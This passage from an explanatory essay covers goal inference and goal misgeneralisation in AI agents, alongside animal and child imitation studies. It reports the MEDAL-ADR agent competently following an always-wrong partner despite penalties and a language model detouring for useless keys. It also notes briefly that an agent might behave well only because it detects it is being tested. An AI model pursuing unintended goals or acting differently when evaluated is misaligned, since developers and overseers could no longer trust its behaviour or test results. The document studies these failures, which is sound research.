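| Agent | Training: score for "block on the pad" | Training: score for "block in the north corner" | Test: score for "block on the pad" | Test: score for "block in the north corner" |
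|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the pad | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the north corner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The analyst still chose which two goals to compare, but the agents' behaviour then determines the result of the comparison. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave the idea to future work.

### When the action is the goal

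A learner that presses the dead switch may want it pressed. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (Uchiyama, 2026) describes imitation as recoding an observed action into a new goal. It is a short workshop paper that proposes a theory and reports no experiment.

His example is an observer who doesn't know that mail exists watching somebody post a letter. Observers normally explain an action by finding a goal they already know about that would make sense of it, but no such goal fits here. The observer can instead adopt the action itself, putting an envelope in the box, as a goal. This takes little effort because the observer doesn't have to imagine what else the person might have been trying to do. It also lets the observer learn behaviour before understanding its purpose.

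Uchiyama compares this to hindsight relabelling, a technique for training agents that can be given different goals. If an agent aims for one place and ends up in another, the algorithm treats the place it reached as the goal, so the agent still learns from the failed attempt. The parallel is loose because relabelling usually turns an outcome into a goal, while imitation turns an action into one.

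Uchiyama proposes another response to the letter, which he calls "theory of environment". The observer suspects that the box is connected to something hidden and starts exploring. In the room, such a learner might hold the dead switch down, press it twice, or check whether anything has changed on the far side of the wall, because it is curious about what the switch does.

So the choice between "goal" and "procedure" is too crude. A learner that presses the dead switch when the door is already open could be following a fixed sequence, pursuing the press as a goal, or investigating. Lopes and colleagues' simulated learner already allowed for goals that include actions, but Uchiyama's account makes such goals central to imitation.

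These explanations still predict different things. If an experimenter moves the dead switch to the opposite wall, a learner that wants it pressed should look for it, while one that repeats its old movements will press the wall where the switch used to be. If the experimenter puts a lid over the switch, the first learner should try to lift the lid. A learner that presses the switch to find out what it does should lose interest after enough presses with no effect. Without predictions like these, calling the press a goal explains nothing because, as with MEG, one can describe any behaviour as its own goal.

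The distinction between a goal and a procedure blurs when the procedure is flexible. A policy might amount to "find the dead switch wherever it is, remove anything in the way, and press it". I doubt it matters much which word we use for such a policy, because an agent that follows it is competently pursuing something its designers didn't want.

Arghal and colleagues ran a related test, without a demonstrator, on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid described in text. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In other grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time.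 It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key.

The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We can't tell from the results whether it was pursuing the key as a goal, following a habit of fetching keys, or merely distracted. But the matching grids do show that a useless object affected its route, and that finding doesn't depend on how we define a goal.

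### What a comparison needs

This suggests a general reply to the sceptics. An experiment doesn't need a complete theory of goals if the explanations it compares predict different behaviour. The Bayesian calculation used earlier for inferring a demonstrator's goal can also compare two explanations, A and B, of a learner's behaviour:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(behaviour | A) ÷ P(behaviour | B)

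How far an observation shifts the odds between two explanations depends only on how likely each explanation makes that observation. Suppose an agent that wants the block on the pad would take it south 90% of the time when the pad is visibly there, and an agent that wants the block in the north corner would do so 5% of the time. Seeing the agent take the block south then shifts the odds by a factor of 18 in favour of the pad, however many other goals are possible.

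One condition is rarely enough, though. Here are the predictions for three explanations of an agent that always delivered the block to a pad in the north corner during training:

| Explanation | Pad hidden in the south corner | Pad visible in the south corner | Pad still in the north corner, but the door has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the block on the pad | Goes north, then keeps looking | Goes south | Goes north |
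| Wants the block in the north corner | Goes north and puts the block down | Goes north | Goes north |
| Repeats its old movements | Goes north and puts the block down | Goes north | Ends up somewhere else |

The hidden pad tests whether an agent goes north because it mistakenly believes the pad is there. Such an agent should behave differently once it arrives and finds nothing. Moving the door then distinguishes an agent that wants to reach the north corner from one that is repeating a route.

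I think this reply works against all three arguments, but only for explanations that somebody has thought of. The formula gives the odds of one explanation against another, so a large factor in favour of the pad explanation doesn't make it probable overall. An agent that takes the block to the brightest patch of floor would also match the first row throughout if the pad were the brightest patch.

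The table also assumes that the agent can notice the changes and act on them. An agent that can't search will put the block down in the north whatever its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that deals with this by first estimating what an agent can do, then assessing how fully it uses those abilities on a task.

A harder problem is that an agent could behave well because doing so serves some other goal. Arghal and colleagues give this as one reason for looking inside the model. If the agent can tell it is being tested, adding more conditions may not help.

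### Looking inside the network

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) train classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to recognise goal-directedness. Their definition compares ways of generating policies, such as picking actions at random or choosing a random reward function and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. They also use sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, because earning those rewards should require looking further ahead.

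A policy's goal-directedness score is how many times more likely it is to have come from the reward-based method than from the random one. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from each method gives a policy probability p of being reward-based, the score is p ÷ (1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent where it was. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less. Moving more often is a reasonable sign that an agent is pursuing something, though an agent that has reached its goal may have good reason to stay there.

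The experiment on language models is further from the definition. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token, or piece of text, and others from only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier learned to tell these copies apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. It also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of maths problems.

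The classifier detected how sparse the training signal had been. Xu and Rivera chose this sparsity as an analogue of sparse reward, but they didn't show independently that a model trained on one token per sequence is more goal-directed than a model trained on every token. The result therefore doesn't establish that the classifier detects goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard give other reasons to doubt such classifiers. It is again unclear how finely to describe a goal. Different networks could also pursue the same goal through different internal processes, so a classifier that works on one might fail on another. And part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while representing only "something yellow".

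To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then tried to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside agents, because the networks didn't act in any environment, and a task that can't be read from raw weights might still be readable from activations. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the type of classifier might explain the failure, although they got the same result with two types.

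Arghal and colleagues found considerably more in GPT-OSS-20B. They used probes, which are small networks trained to read specific information from a model's activations, to reconstruct the grid the model was moving through. The better probe identified about 70% of the cells and placed the goal square less than two steps from its true position on average, even in 15 by 15 grids. Another probe predicted the model's next move 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned about it, compared with 25% for guessing.

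On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had been as the probe reconstructed it, so those mistakes may have come from a false belief about the grid rather than a different goal. I wouldn't put too much weight on that figure, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some matches would happen by chance. The model's moves also fit the true grid more often than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%), which suggests that the probe introduced some of the errors in the reconstruction.

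The probes also do not show that the model used the information they found. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal square had moved. This had no effect when they changed a single layer at the positions where they had read the map. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain other positions. They regard it as an open question whether the information found by the probes influences the model's choices.

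Even a perfect map would not show which destination the agent is pursuing, because an agent trying to move the block to the north corner may also represent exactly where the pad is. To find out, a researcher would need to identify the part of the network that selects between the two destinations and show that changing it changes where the block goes.

Internal detectors can also fail when conditions change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a probe for hallucinations in an AI agent that imagines web page elements. Using the probe to adjust the agent's activations cut hallucinations by up to 85%. But when the researchers presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the probe became much less accurate and the adjustments much less effective. The probe had apparently learned something about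 the format as well as the hallucinations. A probe for goals could likewise learn to detect "north" instead of "pad", so researchers would have to move the pad to test the probe as well.

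## An agent tested with an animal imitation task

MEDAL-ADR, an agent from Google DeepMind, appears to be the only AI system that has been tested both with an imitation task designed for animals and for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. In the imitation test, it matched its demonstrator every time. In the goal misgeneralisation test, it kept following a misleading partner and incurring penalties. Its weights stayed fixed in both tests, so anything it learned from a partner was learned within an episode.

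### Spheres in a hidden order

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained the agent in simulated landscapes with bumps, obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent earns points by repeatedly visiting the spheres in a particular order, which it doesn't know at the start. The first sphere it enters always gives it a point, and each correct sphere after that gives another. If it enters a wrong sphere, it loses a point and continues as if that sphere had been its first. The order works in both directions, so if red, blue, green, yellow is correct, so is yellow, green, blue, red.

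With n spheres, an agent that picks an order at random has a 2 ÷ (n − 1)! chance of being right, which is one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five. The order and positions of the spheres change between episodes, so memorising one route in training doesn't help.

A scripted bot called the expert knows the order and keeps running the circuit. The agent earns nothing for following it, but following is an easy way to find the right spheres. During training, the expert vanishes and reappears at random. The chance of a switch at each time step is initially 20 in 1,800, which gives about 20 switches per 1,800-step episode. This "expert dropout" favours agents that remember the circuit while the expert is hidden.

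The agent senses the distance and type of the objects around it, and the colours of the spheres. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, its network also receives the reward from the previous step, so the agent has access to its own penalties. This matters for the misgeneralisation test.

### The training ingredients

MEDAL-ADR is named after the components of its training: memory, an expert, dropout, an attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. The memory is a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The attention loss is an extra signal that trains the network to track the expert's position. Automatic domain randomisation widens the range of tasks as the agent improves, for instance by introducing larger worlds and more obstacles.

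Bhoopchand and colleagues removed these ingredients in turn and trained each version ten times. Without an expert, the agent learned to avoid the spheres. It also scored zero without memory or the attention loss. Without dropout, it could follow the expert but couldn't continue alone. Automatic domain randomisation mattered mainly in complicated worlds, where agents trained without it scored much lower.

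One training run in a small, empty world, without automatic domain randomisation, went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the expert, then to remember the circuit after the expert had gone. In the last phase, it worked out the correct order without needing the expert, by trying spheres and using the results, and then ran the circuit more efficiently than the expert did.

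The researchers deliberately kept MEDAL-ADR out of that last phase. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the preprint of the study, explains that they made the tasks hard enough that learning from the expert stayed more rewarding than acting independently. This made sense in a study of social learning, but it means the agent that later followed a bad partner had been trained by a process designed to keep it dependent on partners.

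### A score for learning from the expert

To measure how much the agent gains from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores in three kinds of episode. The expert is present throughout in the first (A_full), for the first half in the second (A_half), and never in the third (A_solo). E is the expert's own score. The cultural transmission metric, or CT, is:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) ÷ E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) ÷ E

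Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 if the expert stays throughout, 10 if the expert leaves halfway, and 0 alone. Its CT is ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20, or 0.75. These scores are invented, as are the others in this table.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the expert and never finds the order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
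| Ignores the expert and finds the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows but doesn't remember | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers, both imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

A score of 0 can therefore mean that an agent cannot do the task or that it needs no help. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) gives an example of competent agents with low scores. In that environment, CT was about −0.06 without an attention-style training signal and −0.01 with one. The expert scored 15.8, and the solo agents' score, calculated from the CT formula, was about 15.4, so they had little to gain by watching the expert.

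The preprint acknowledges that a score of 0.75 is also ambiguous. MEDAL-ADR reached 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks with four spheres in an empty world, where the expert was a recording of a member of the research team. A separate recall test gives clearer evidence that the agent remembered. After the expert left at 900 steps, the agent continued to score well for several more periods of 900 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps each.

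The metric was also designed for demonstrators worth copying. Suppose an agent scores 0 alone and its demonstrator scores −20. If the agent copies the demonstrator so faithfully that it also scores −20, whether the demonstrator stays or leaves halfway, its CT is 1. A perfect score for learning from a partner therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent benefits.

### From budgerigars to spheres

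An animal may do better in company because company makes it more active, or because a companion draws its attention to the right object. The two-action task controls for both effects by showing every learner a demonstrator solving the same problem, but half see one solution and half see another that is equally good. If each group favours the solution it saw, the difference must come from what the demonstrations showed.

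The method goes back to a 1965 experiment on budgerigars by Dawson and Foss, which used three actions. Five birds each watched another budgerigar uncover a food dish by pushing the cover off with its beak, lifting it off with its beak, or dislodging it with a foot. Each observer then used the method it had seen. Galef, Manzig and Field repeated the experiment in *Imitation learning in budgerigars* (1986). Their first attempt failed and a modified version succeeded, but *Budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) Copy Virtual Demonstrators in a Two-Action Test* (Mottley and Heyes, 2003) describes the effect as brief and only marginally significant.

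Heyes and Saggerson (2002), in *Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar*, got a more durable result. Their budgerigars watched a demonstrator remove a stopper from a food box by pulling it up or pushing it down. The observers then got food whichever method they used. They favoured the direction they had seen. Of the 15 birds that fed after their first recorded removal, 11 had moved the stopper the same way as their demonstrator.

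Even so, a matching choice doesn't show that the bird copied a body movement. It could have learned that the stopper goes up, which would be emulation. Heyes and Saggerson say that most two-action tests have this problem. An exception is the experiment in *True Imitative Learning in Pigeons*, where demonstrators either pecked a treadle or stepped on it. Both actions pushed the treadle down, so the observers couldn't learn from its movement which one to use. Heyes and Saggerson point out a different weakness in that experiment. Birds tend to peck at things they associate with food, and watching another pigeon peck the treadle may create that association.

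Bhoopchand and colleagues adapted the task, using the two directions of the circuit as the two actions. Both directions earn the same reward, and the expert had used each equally often in training. They ran 1,000 trials, in pairs of episodes where the expert demonstrated opposite directions. The agent went in the demonstrated direction in every correct circuit it completed. If the demonstration had made no difference, we would expect about half of these circuits to match it.

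This is very strong evidence that information passed from the expert to the agent during the episode. The calculation leaves out incorrect and unfinished circuits, so the result isn't a success rate. It also doesn't measure whether the agent copied the form of the expert's movements. The supplement defines fidelity in this task as reliably reproducing the expert's correct patterns of sphere visits, so an agent could get a perfect result while walking, turning and jumping quite differently from the expert.

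Faithful copying does not show that the agent worked out what the expert was trying to do. In *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue that such copying can emerge from ordinary trial-and-error learning without explicit deliberation.

### A path or an order

After watching the expert, the agent might remember a path through the landscape, or it might remember the order of the colours and find its own way to each sphere. Both lead to the same behaviour in the two-action test because the spheres stay put for the whole episode. Reversing the expert's direction reverses both the path and the order, so even 1,000 perfect trials can't show which one the agent remembered.

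Bhoopchand and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose a check in which the spheres move at the moment the expert leaves but the correct order stays the same. Suppose the correct order is red, blue, green, yellow, and those spheres start in the north, east, south and west, respectively. When the expert leaves, the experimenter swaps the blue and green spheres. The table shows the points for a full lap once the agent is running continuously.

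| What the agent remembers | Places it visits | Colours it visits | Points per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path | North, east, south, west | Red, green, blue, yellow | 0 |
| The order of colours | North, south, east, west | Red, blue, green, yellow | 4 |

The agent that remembers the path scores 0 overall because half its moves happen to be correct. For example, going from green to blue is correct because the order also works in reverse. The sequence of visits is therefore better evidence than the score, since an agent that did nothing could also score 0.

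Nobody appears to have published a result from this check. The preprint reports that the agent could learn and recall the circuit from an expert with up to 30% noise in its movements, so it evidently doesn't need a clean path to copy. But a noisy expert still leads the agent to the same spheres in the same places, so that result doesn't show whether the agent learned a goal or only a procedure.

Heyes and Saggerson ran a similar test with budgerigars. The box had a blue stopper and a black one, and the demonstrator always removed the same colour. When the stoppers kept their positions, the observers initially preferred to approach the one their demonstrator had used. This preference disappeared when the positions varied, so colour alone had not been guiding the birds. They still copied the direction of the movement in both conditions. Moving the stoppers thus showed that the birds' preference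 for a stopper depended on its location, but their copying of the movement did not.

Running the check on MEDAL-ADR would require a control. The spheres never moved during an episode in training, so the agent might fail after a swap because the change disrupts its memory or navigation. To test this, the experimenter could swap the spheres while the expert is still present, let the expert run the new circuit, and then remove the expert. If the agent can repeat the new circuit alone, it can evidently cope with the swap.

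If the agent followed the colours to their new places, that would show it had learned something more general than a route, but not that it had inferred a goal. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simulated learners watched an expert in a grid world whose layout could change, and they developed flexible representations of that world without trying to infer the expert's goals.

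### A partner that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues tested the same agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always goes to an incorrect sphere next. They also tested it with an expert and with a partner that moved at random. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. Unlike in training, the partner stayed for the whole episode.

The agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy. Acting randomly or doing nothing usually earns 0 or 1 point in this environment. An agent that follows an anti-expert into 20 spheres gains one point for the first and loses one for each of the other 19, for a total of −18. Ideally, the agent would have stopped following the anti-expert after the penalty at the second sphere and started exploring for itself.

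The reward during training was correct, since the agent earned points only for visiting spheres in the right order, so Shah and colleagues classify the result as goal misgeneralisation. They describe it as found "in the wild" because nobody designed the agent to fail this way, whereas they built several of their other examples to show this kind of failure. That makes it better evidence that the problem can arise by accident, though we can't tell from one case how often it does.

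Bhoopchand and colleagues had seen related behaviour in individual episodes. When the bot demonstrated an incorrect circuit and then disappeared, the agent kept running that circuit alone. Both results fit the goal of repeating what the bot demonstrated better than the goal of staying close to it. An agent with only the second goal would have had no reason to continue once the bot had gone.

Shah and colleagues turned the agent's observations upside down to show what a capability failure looks like. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it still crossed obstacles and reached one sphere after another, so the bad score didn't come from a general breakdown. The comparison also shows how competence can make a failure worse, because a capable agent can enter many more wrong spheres than a stuck one.

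### What the agent could have done instead

The upside-down test doesn't show whether the agent was capable of the intended task. This matters because a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if a little tuning could fix it. With an anti-expert as its only partner, the agent would have to discover the correct order by itself, but Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it can't solve the task when the bot is absent.

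That may well be the case here. The agent in the small, empty world eventually learned to find the order by experiment, so MEDAL-ADR might need only a little more training to do the same. Researchers could test this directly by training it briefly with anti-experts and comparing its progress with a new network's. No one seems to have reported such a comparison, so the strict diagnosis remains unproven.

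But the inability to find the order can't fully explain the result, because the agent could have scored higher by avoiding the spheres, as agents trained without an expert learned to do.

The agent could also be following the partner because it falsely believes that the partner knows the correct order. Partners in training always knew it, so a penalty there would usually have meant that the agent had made a mistake, and returning to the partner's route was sensible. An agent with this false belief may still be aiming for the correct order.

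An experimenter could use two partners to test whether penalties influence the agent's choice. One partner demonstrates an incorrect circuit and the other a correct one, and each leaves after its demonstration. The correct partner goes first in half the episodes. An agent that repeats the latest demonstration will run the correct circuit only when the correct partner came second, while an agent that uses its rewards should run it in both cases. The test doesn't require the agent to discover anything alone, but the experimenter would have to confirm that it can remember the first circuit while watching the second.

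If the agent always repeated the latest circuit, we still wouldn't know whether it had the wrong goal or an unshakeable belief in its partners. The difference may not matter much to someone deploying the agent, since penalties wouldn't change its behaviour either way.

### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues find it unsurprising that the agent follows bad demonstrations, because it had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggest training it with varied partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives. The agent should then learn when to copy, whom to copy, and when to explore for itself.

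No one seems to have published an attempt to retrain MEDAL-ADR this way. The closest later work includes *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026), which studies learners that draw on others who may not be experts. These learners choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, a much simpler problem than finding and remembering a route.

Shah and colleagues tested more varied training in CoinRun, a video game where the agent must collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the researchers varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it anywhere.

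It is encouraging that so little variety was enough, but a coin's position varies along a single line, while a partner can be unreliable in many ways. In one episode in the preprint, the bot ran the correct circuit for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent kept following. Training with partners that are wrong from the start might not prepare an agent for one that goes wrong later. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that developers have trouble anticipating all the variety that will matter.

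A retrained agent should take the two-action test again as well as the anti-expert test. An agent that had learned to ignore all partners would easily resist the anti-expert, but it could no longer learn from a good partner. The retraining worked if the agent still matches the direction of reliable experts and stops following unreliable partners once the penalties begin.

### The "goal neuron"

Bhoopchand and colleagues also found that one of the 512 units in the agent's memory becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active until it leaves. They call this unit the goal neuron. It responds even when the expert is absent or the agent receives no reward. In one episode, it responded both times the agent entered the same sphere, although only the first visit earned a reward.

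The "goal" in the neuron's name is the researchers' word for a sphere in this environment. The neuron's activity indicates that the agent is inside a sphere, but not which sphere it will visit next or whether it is following a path, an order of colours or its partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues observed the neuron without altering it, so they didn't establish that it affects what the agent does.

The researchers also studied a "social neuron", whose activity shows whether the expert is present. They trained a classifier to detect the expert from the agent's memory, then replaced the neuron's activity with random values to see how much the classifier depended on it. This helps locate the information about the expert's presence, but again doesn't show that the agent uses it.

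Another observation in the preprint may be relevant to the anti-expert result. When the agent was alone, the goal neuron responded less strongly to a sphere that brought a penalty, but the penalty did not have this effect when an expert was present. The researchers suggest that the neuron's activity reflects anticipated reward. If so, the agent may continue to expect a reward from each sphere its partner leads it to, even after a series of penalties.

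The evidence for this comes from plots of a few episodes, so it is only tentative. A researcher could test this by suppressing the neuron while the agent is with an anti-expert. If the agent stopped following the anti-expert but could still navigate normally, the neuron probably helps cause the following.

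## Ghost displays: objects that move without a demonstrator

MEDAL-ADR always had a visible partner to learn from, so its tests can't show whether it could have learned from changes in its surroundings alone. Ghost displays test for this in animals and children, since the learner sees only the objects move and can't copy anyone's actions. The results are hard to interpret because ghost displays tend to remove more than the actions. The learner also can't see anyone trying to achieve anything, and it is often alone.

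### Fishing line and touchscreens

Most ghost displays in animal research use fishing line to move the object. Hopper, Holmes and colleagues (2013) trace the method to the 1970s and the name to 2002 in *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*. In their experiment, they tied a clear line to a small sliding door and discreetly pulled the door aside while a monkey watched.

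The door was part of a device called the Slide-box. *An Evaluation of the Efficacy of Video Displays for Use With Chimpanzees* (Hopper, Lambeth and Schapiro, 2012) describes the chimpanzee version as an acrylic cube, 32 cm on each side, with a grape behind a door in the front. The door slides left or right with equal ease, and either direction uncovers the grape. The experimenter can therefore measure whether the learner opens the door, which it may manage just by fiddling, and also whether it slides the door in the direction it saw, as in any two-action task.

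On a computer, a program can highlight pictures on a touchscreen in the right order, with no hand touching them.

Results from a ghost display mean little without other conditions for comparison. One group should see no display, since some animals will solve the task by themselves. Another should watch a live demonstrator, to test whether the animals can learn the task by watching. Calcutt (2012), in *Capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) do not match the actions of a ghost*, found that capuchins matched neither a ghost nor a live model, so the missing demonstrator can't explain their failure to match the ghost. An enhanced ghost display adds an idle companion, which restores some of the social presence missing from an ordinary ghost display.

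### Chimpanzees at the sliding door

In 2008, Lydia Hopper and colleagues gave the Slide-box to chimpanzees and children. Eight of each watched alone as the door moved by itself, and all sixteen later opened it at least once. Another eight chimpanzees watched a familiar chimpanzee slide the door. All eight opened it, and seven first pushed it in the demonstrated direction. At least half never pushed it the other way.

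The ghost display had a weaker effect on direction. Tennie and colleagues, who reviewed the early ghost studies in their floating-peanut paper, report that the chimpanzees matched the door's direction only on the first trial, and only when another chimpanzee was in the room. Hopper (2008), in *Dissection of observational learning among chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, still counts this as the first evidence from a ghost display that chimpanzees emulate.

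The matching understandably faded, since a chimpanzee that has obtained a grape can go by its own experience, and either direction works. Chimpanzees that had watched a live model had the same experience but mostly stuck to the direction they had seen.

When Hopper and colleagues later gave the box to 12 chimpanzees without any demonstration, only 6 opened the door. This was significantly worse than the 8 out of 8 that succeeded after a live model (p = 0.04). The ghost group also scored 8 out of 8, so the same result applies to it. This compares separate studies, but it suggests that chimpanzees on their own learned from the ghost that the door slides, even though they didn't adopt its direction.

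The 2012 study also used a film, which shows a demonstrator's actions without putting anyone in the room. Twenty-four chimpanzees watched an unfamiliar male push the door 50 times. Twenty then opened it, but only 13 matched his direction at first, which could easily be chance. Seeing the actions was therefore not enough to produce reliable matching at the first attempt. Over all their pushes, though, the chimpanzees favoured the direction in their film.

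### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

The Slide-box was a second attempt. In *Experimental studies of traditions and underlying transmission processes in chimpanzees*, Hopper, Spiteri and colleagues (2007) had used a harder tool task with two solutions, lifting and poking. Chimpanzees learned from a trained chimpanzee but performed at chance after watching the device work by itself. They had no companion during that ghost display, so we can't tell whether they needed company or an easier task.

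Task difficulty matters for children too. Hopper, Flynn and colleagues (2010), in *Observational learning of tool use in children*, used a tool task that only one child in a comparison group solved without a demonstrator. When children learned the technique from one another, it passed unchanged down a chain of 20. Children who saw one of two ghost displays succeeded less often than those who had watched a demonstrator, and they did not consistently match the technique they had seen.

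A task can also be too easy. In *Push or pull*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2006) showed great apes of all four species a box whose door could be pushed or pulled open. Some watched a demonstrator open it, and others saw it open by itself. Most of the apes opened the box, including most of those that had seen no display, and neither kind of display influenced whether they pushed or pulled. The study also tested children, and 18-month-olds followed the demonstrator but not the ghost display, while 24-month-olds followed both. The apes' results don't show that they need a demonstrator, because the demonstrator didn't influence their method either. A barrier between the apes and the demonstrator may have contributed to this.

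Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010), in *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, suggest that copying shows up only in an optimal zone of difficulty, because apes ignore demonstrations they don't need and can't use ones that are beyond them. This is plausible, but they admit that the zone is very hard to locate in advance, which makes it easy to explain away any failure to copy.

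Nut-cracking was probably outside the zone. In *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, Neadle, Bandini and Tennie (2020) hung a wooden hammer on fishing line and dropped it onto macadamia nuts, up to 30 times in each of five trials. Ten of the 13 chimpanzees watched at least once. None of them cracked a nut with a tool, even after a person demonstrated the whole action. Most were well past the age when wild chimpanzees learn the skill, and some were already opening the nuts with their teeth.

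The hammer display wasn't strictly a ghost display, either. A keeper steadied the hammer before it fell and then handed the broken nut to a chimpanzee, so there was plenty of evidence that somebody wanted the nut open. If the chimpanzees had succeeded, it would have been hard to say that they had learned from the objects alone.

### Monkeys, company and rewards

None of the eight squirrel monkeys that saw the fishing-line display moved the door. In two groups that each included a trained monkey, 14 of 21 observers moved it. But those groups had at least ten 20-minute sessions with the box, while each monkey that saw the fishing-line display had ten minutes alone with it.

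A fairer comparison is with monkeys that had the box for ten minutes in pairs with no demonstration, of which 4 out of 14 succeeded. If the eight monkeys that saw the ghost display had the same chance of success, all of them would fail about 7% of the time, so their failure isn't strong evidence of anything. They were also tested alone, which may have made them less willing to explore. In a larger group without a trained monkey, 7 of 13 eventually worked out how to open the door.

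None of the monkeys that watched the ghost display touched the door, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any noticed which way it moved. Hopper and colleagues first treat the failure as tentative evidence against object movement re-enactment, but then propose that re-enactment is probably why monkeys in the groups matched their demonstrator. They suggest repeating the ghost display with a companion present, which would help decide between these interpretations.

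Macaques have learned by watching a computer make choices. In *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, Ferrucci, Nougaret and Genovesio (2019) trained three rhesus monkeys on problems that each showed two objects on a touchscreen, one of which earned a reward. In the first run through five problems, the monkey, a person or the computer made the choices, and about half were correct. The monkey always made the choices in the second run. The table shows how often each monkey was correct in that run, where guessing would give 50%.

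| Who chose in the first run | Monkey M | Monkey S | Monkey D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monkey itself | 81.7% | 92.3% | 80.3% |
| A person | 70.7% | 86.3% | 76.0% |
| The computer | 62.7% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

In an earlier experiment, two macaques learned a sequence of pictures from an expert monkey but not from a screen that ran by itself in an empty chamber next door. Ferrucci and colleagues give several possible reasons why their results differed. Their monkeys sat facing the screen with their heads fixed, so they were unlikely to miss the display. The monkeys also received the reward whenever the computer chose correctly.

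That reward makes this an unusual ghost display. A monkey could learn which object leads to a reward without treating the computer's choice as a demonstration. Two of the monkeys did better after watching the computer make a mistake than after watching it choose correctly, the opposite of what we would expect if they were copying. They were learning about results, but under conditions close to ordinary trial and error.

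### Four-year-olds and a computer ghost

Subiaul and colleagues asked whether children learn from ghost displays by imagining an agent behind them. Four-year-olds had to touch three pictures in a particular order. In a demonstration, the screen highlighted the pictures in that order three times, either on its own or as a person touched them. The pictures changed places between trials, so the children couldn't succeed by copying a path across the screen.

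In the first experiment, the children practised on other pictures for about five minutes beforehand. Later experiments had no practice. The ranges below cover groups that saw slightly different versions. Guessing would succeed about one time in six.

| Practice beforehand | Correct at first attempt after a ghost | Correct at first attempt after a person |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 43–50% | 57–69% |
| No | 5–11% | 65% |

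The last figure is for children who saw the computer highlight the same pictures the person touched. When the computer highlighted different pictures, 35% succeeded.

Children learned much better from the ghost display if they had practised first, but they could learn from a person without practice. Presumably they had to find out that the flashing border meant "touch this one", which was obvious when they saw someone touching the pictures.

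Imagining an agent didn't have the same effect. Before some of the ghost displays, an experimenter told the children that the computer was alive and liked being tickled, or that it needed power, but this made no significant difference to their learning. Among children who had no practice, those who saw a ghost display credited the computer with more agency than those who saw a person and computer agree, yet they learned much less.

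### Do ghosts have goals?

Tennie and colleagues suggest that the lack of goal information in ghost displays may explain some of the failures. A learner that depends on understanding goals will do badly without that information, even if it ignores actions. They think this may also be why the enhanced display at the sliding door had only a brief effect, since the companion didn't operate the device.

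The goal emulator described earlier, which wants whatever the demonstrator wanted, shows how this could happen. It valued putting the block on the pad at 1, minus 0.4 for the effort. Now suppose it sees the block float to the pad and thinks there is only a 20% chance that someone is moving it. Putting the block on the pad is then worth 0.2, less than the 0.4 for effort, so it does nothing. A learner that is very good at inferring goals can therefore fail a ghost test completely.

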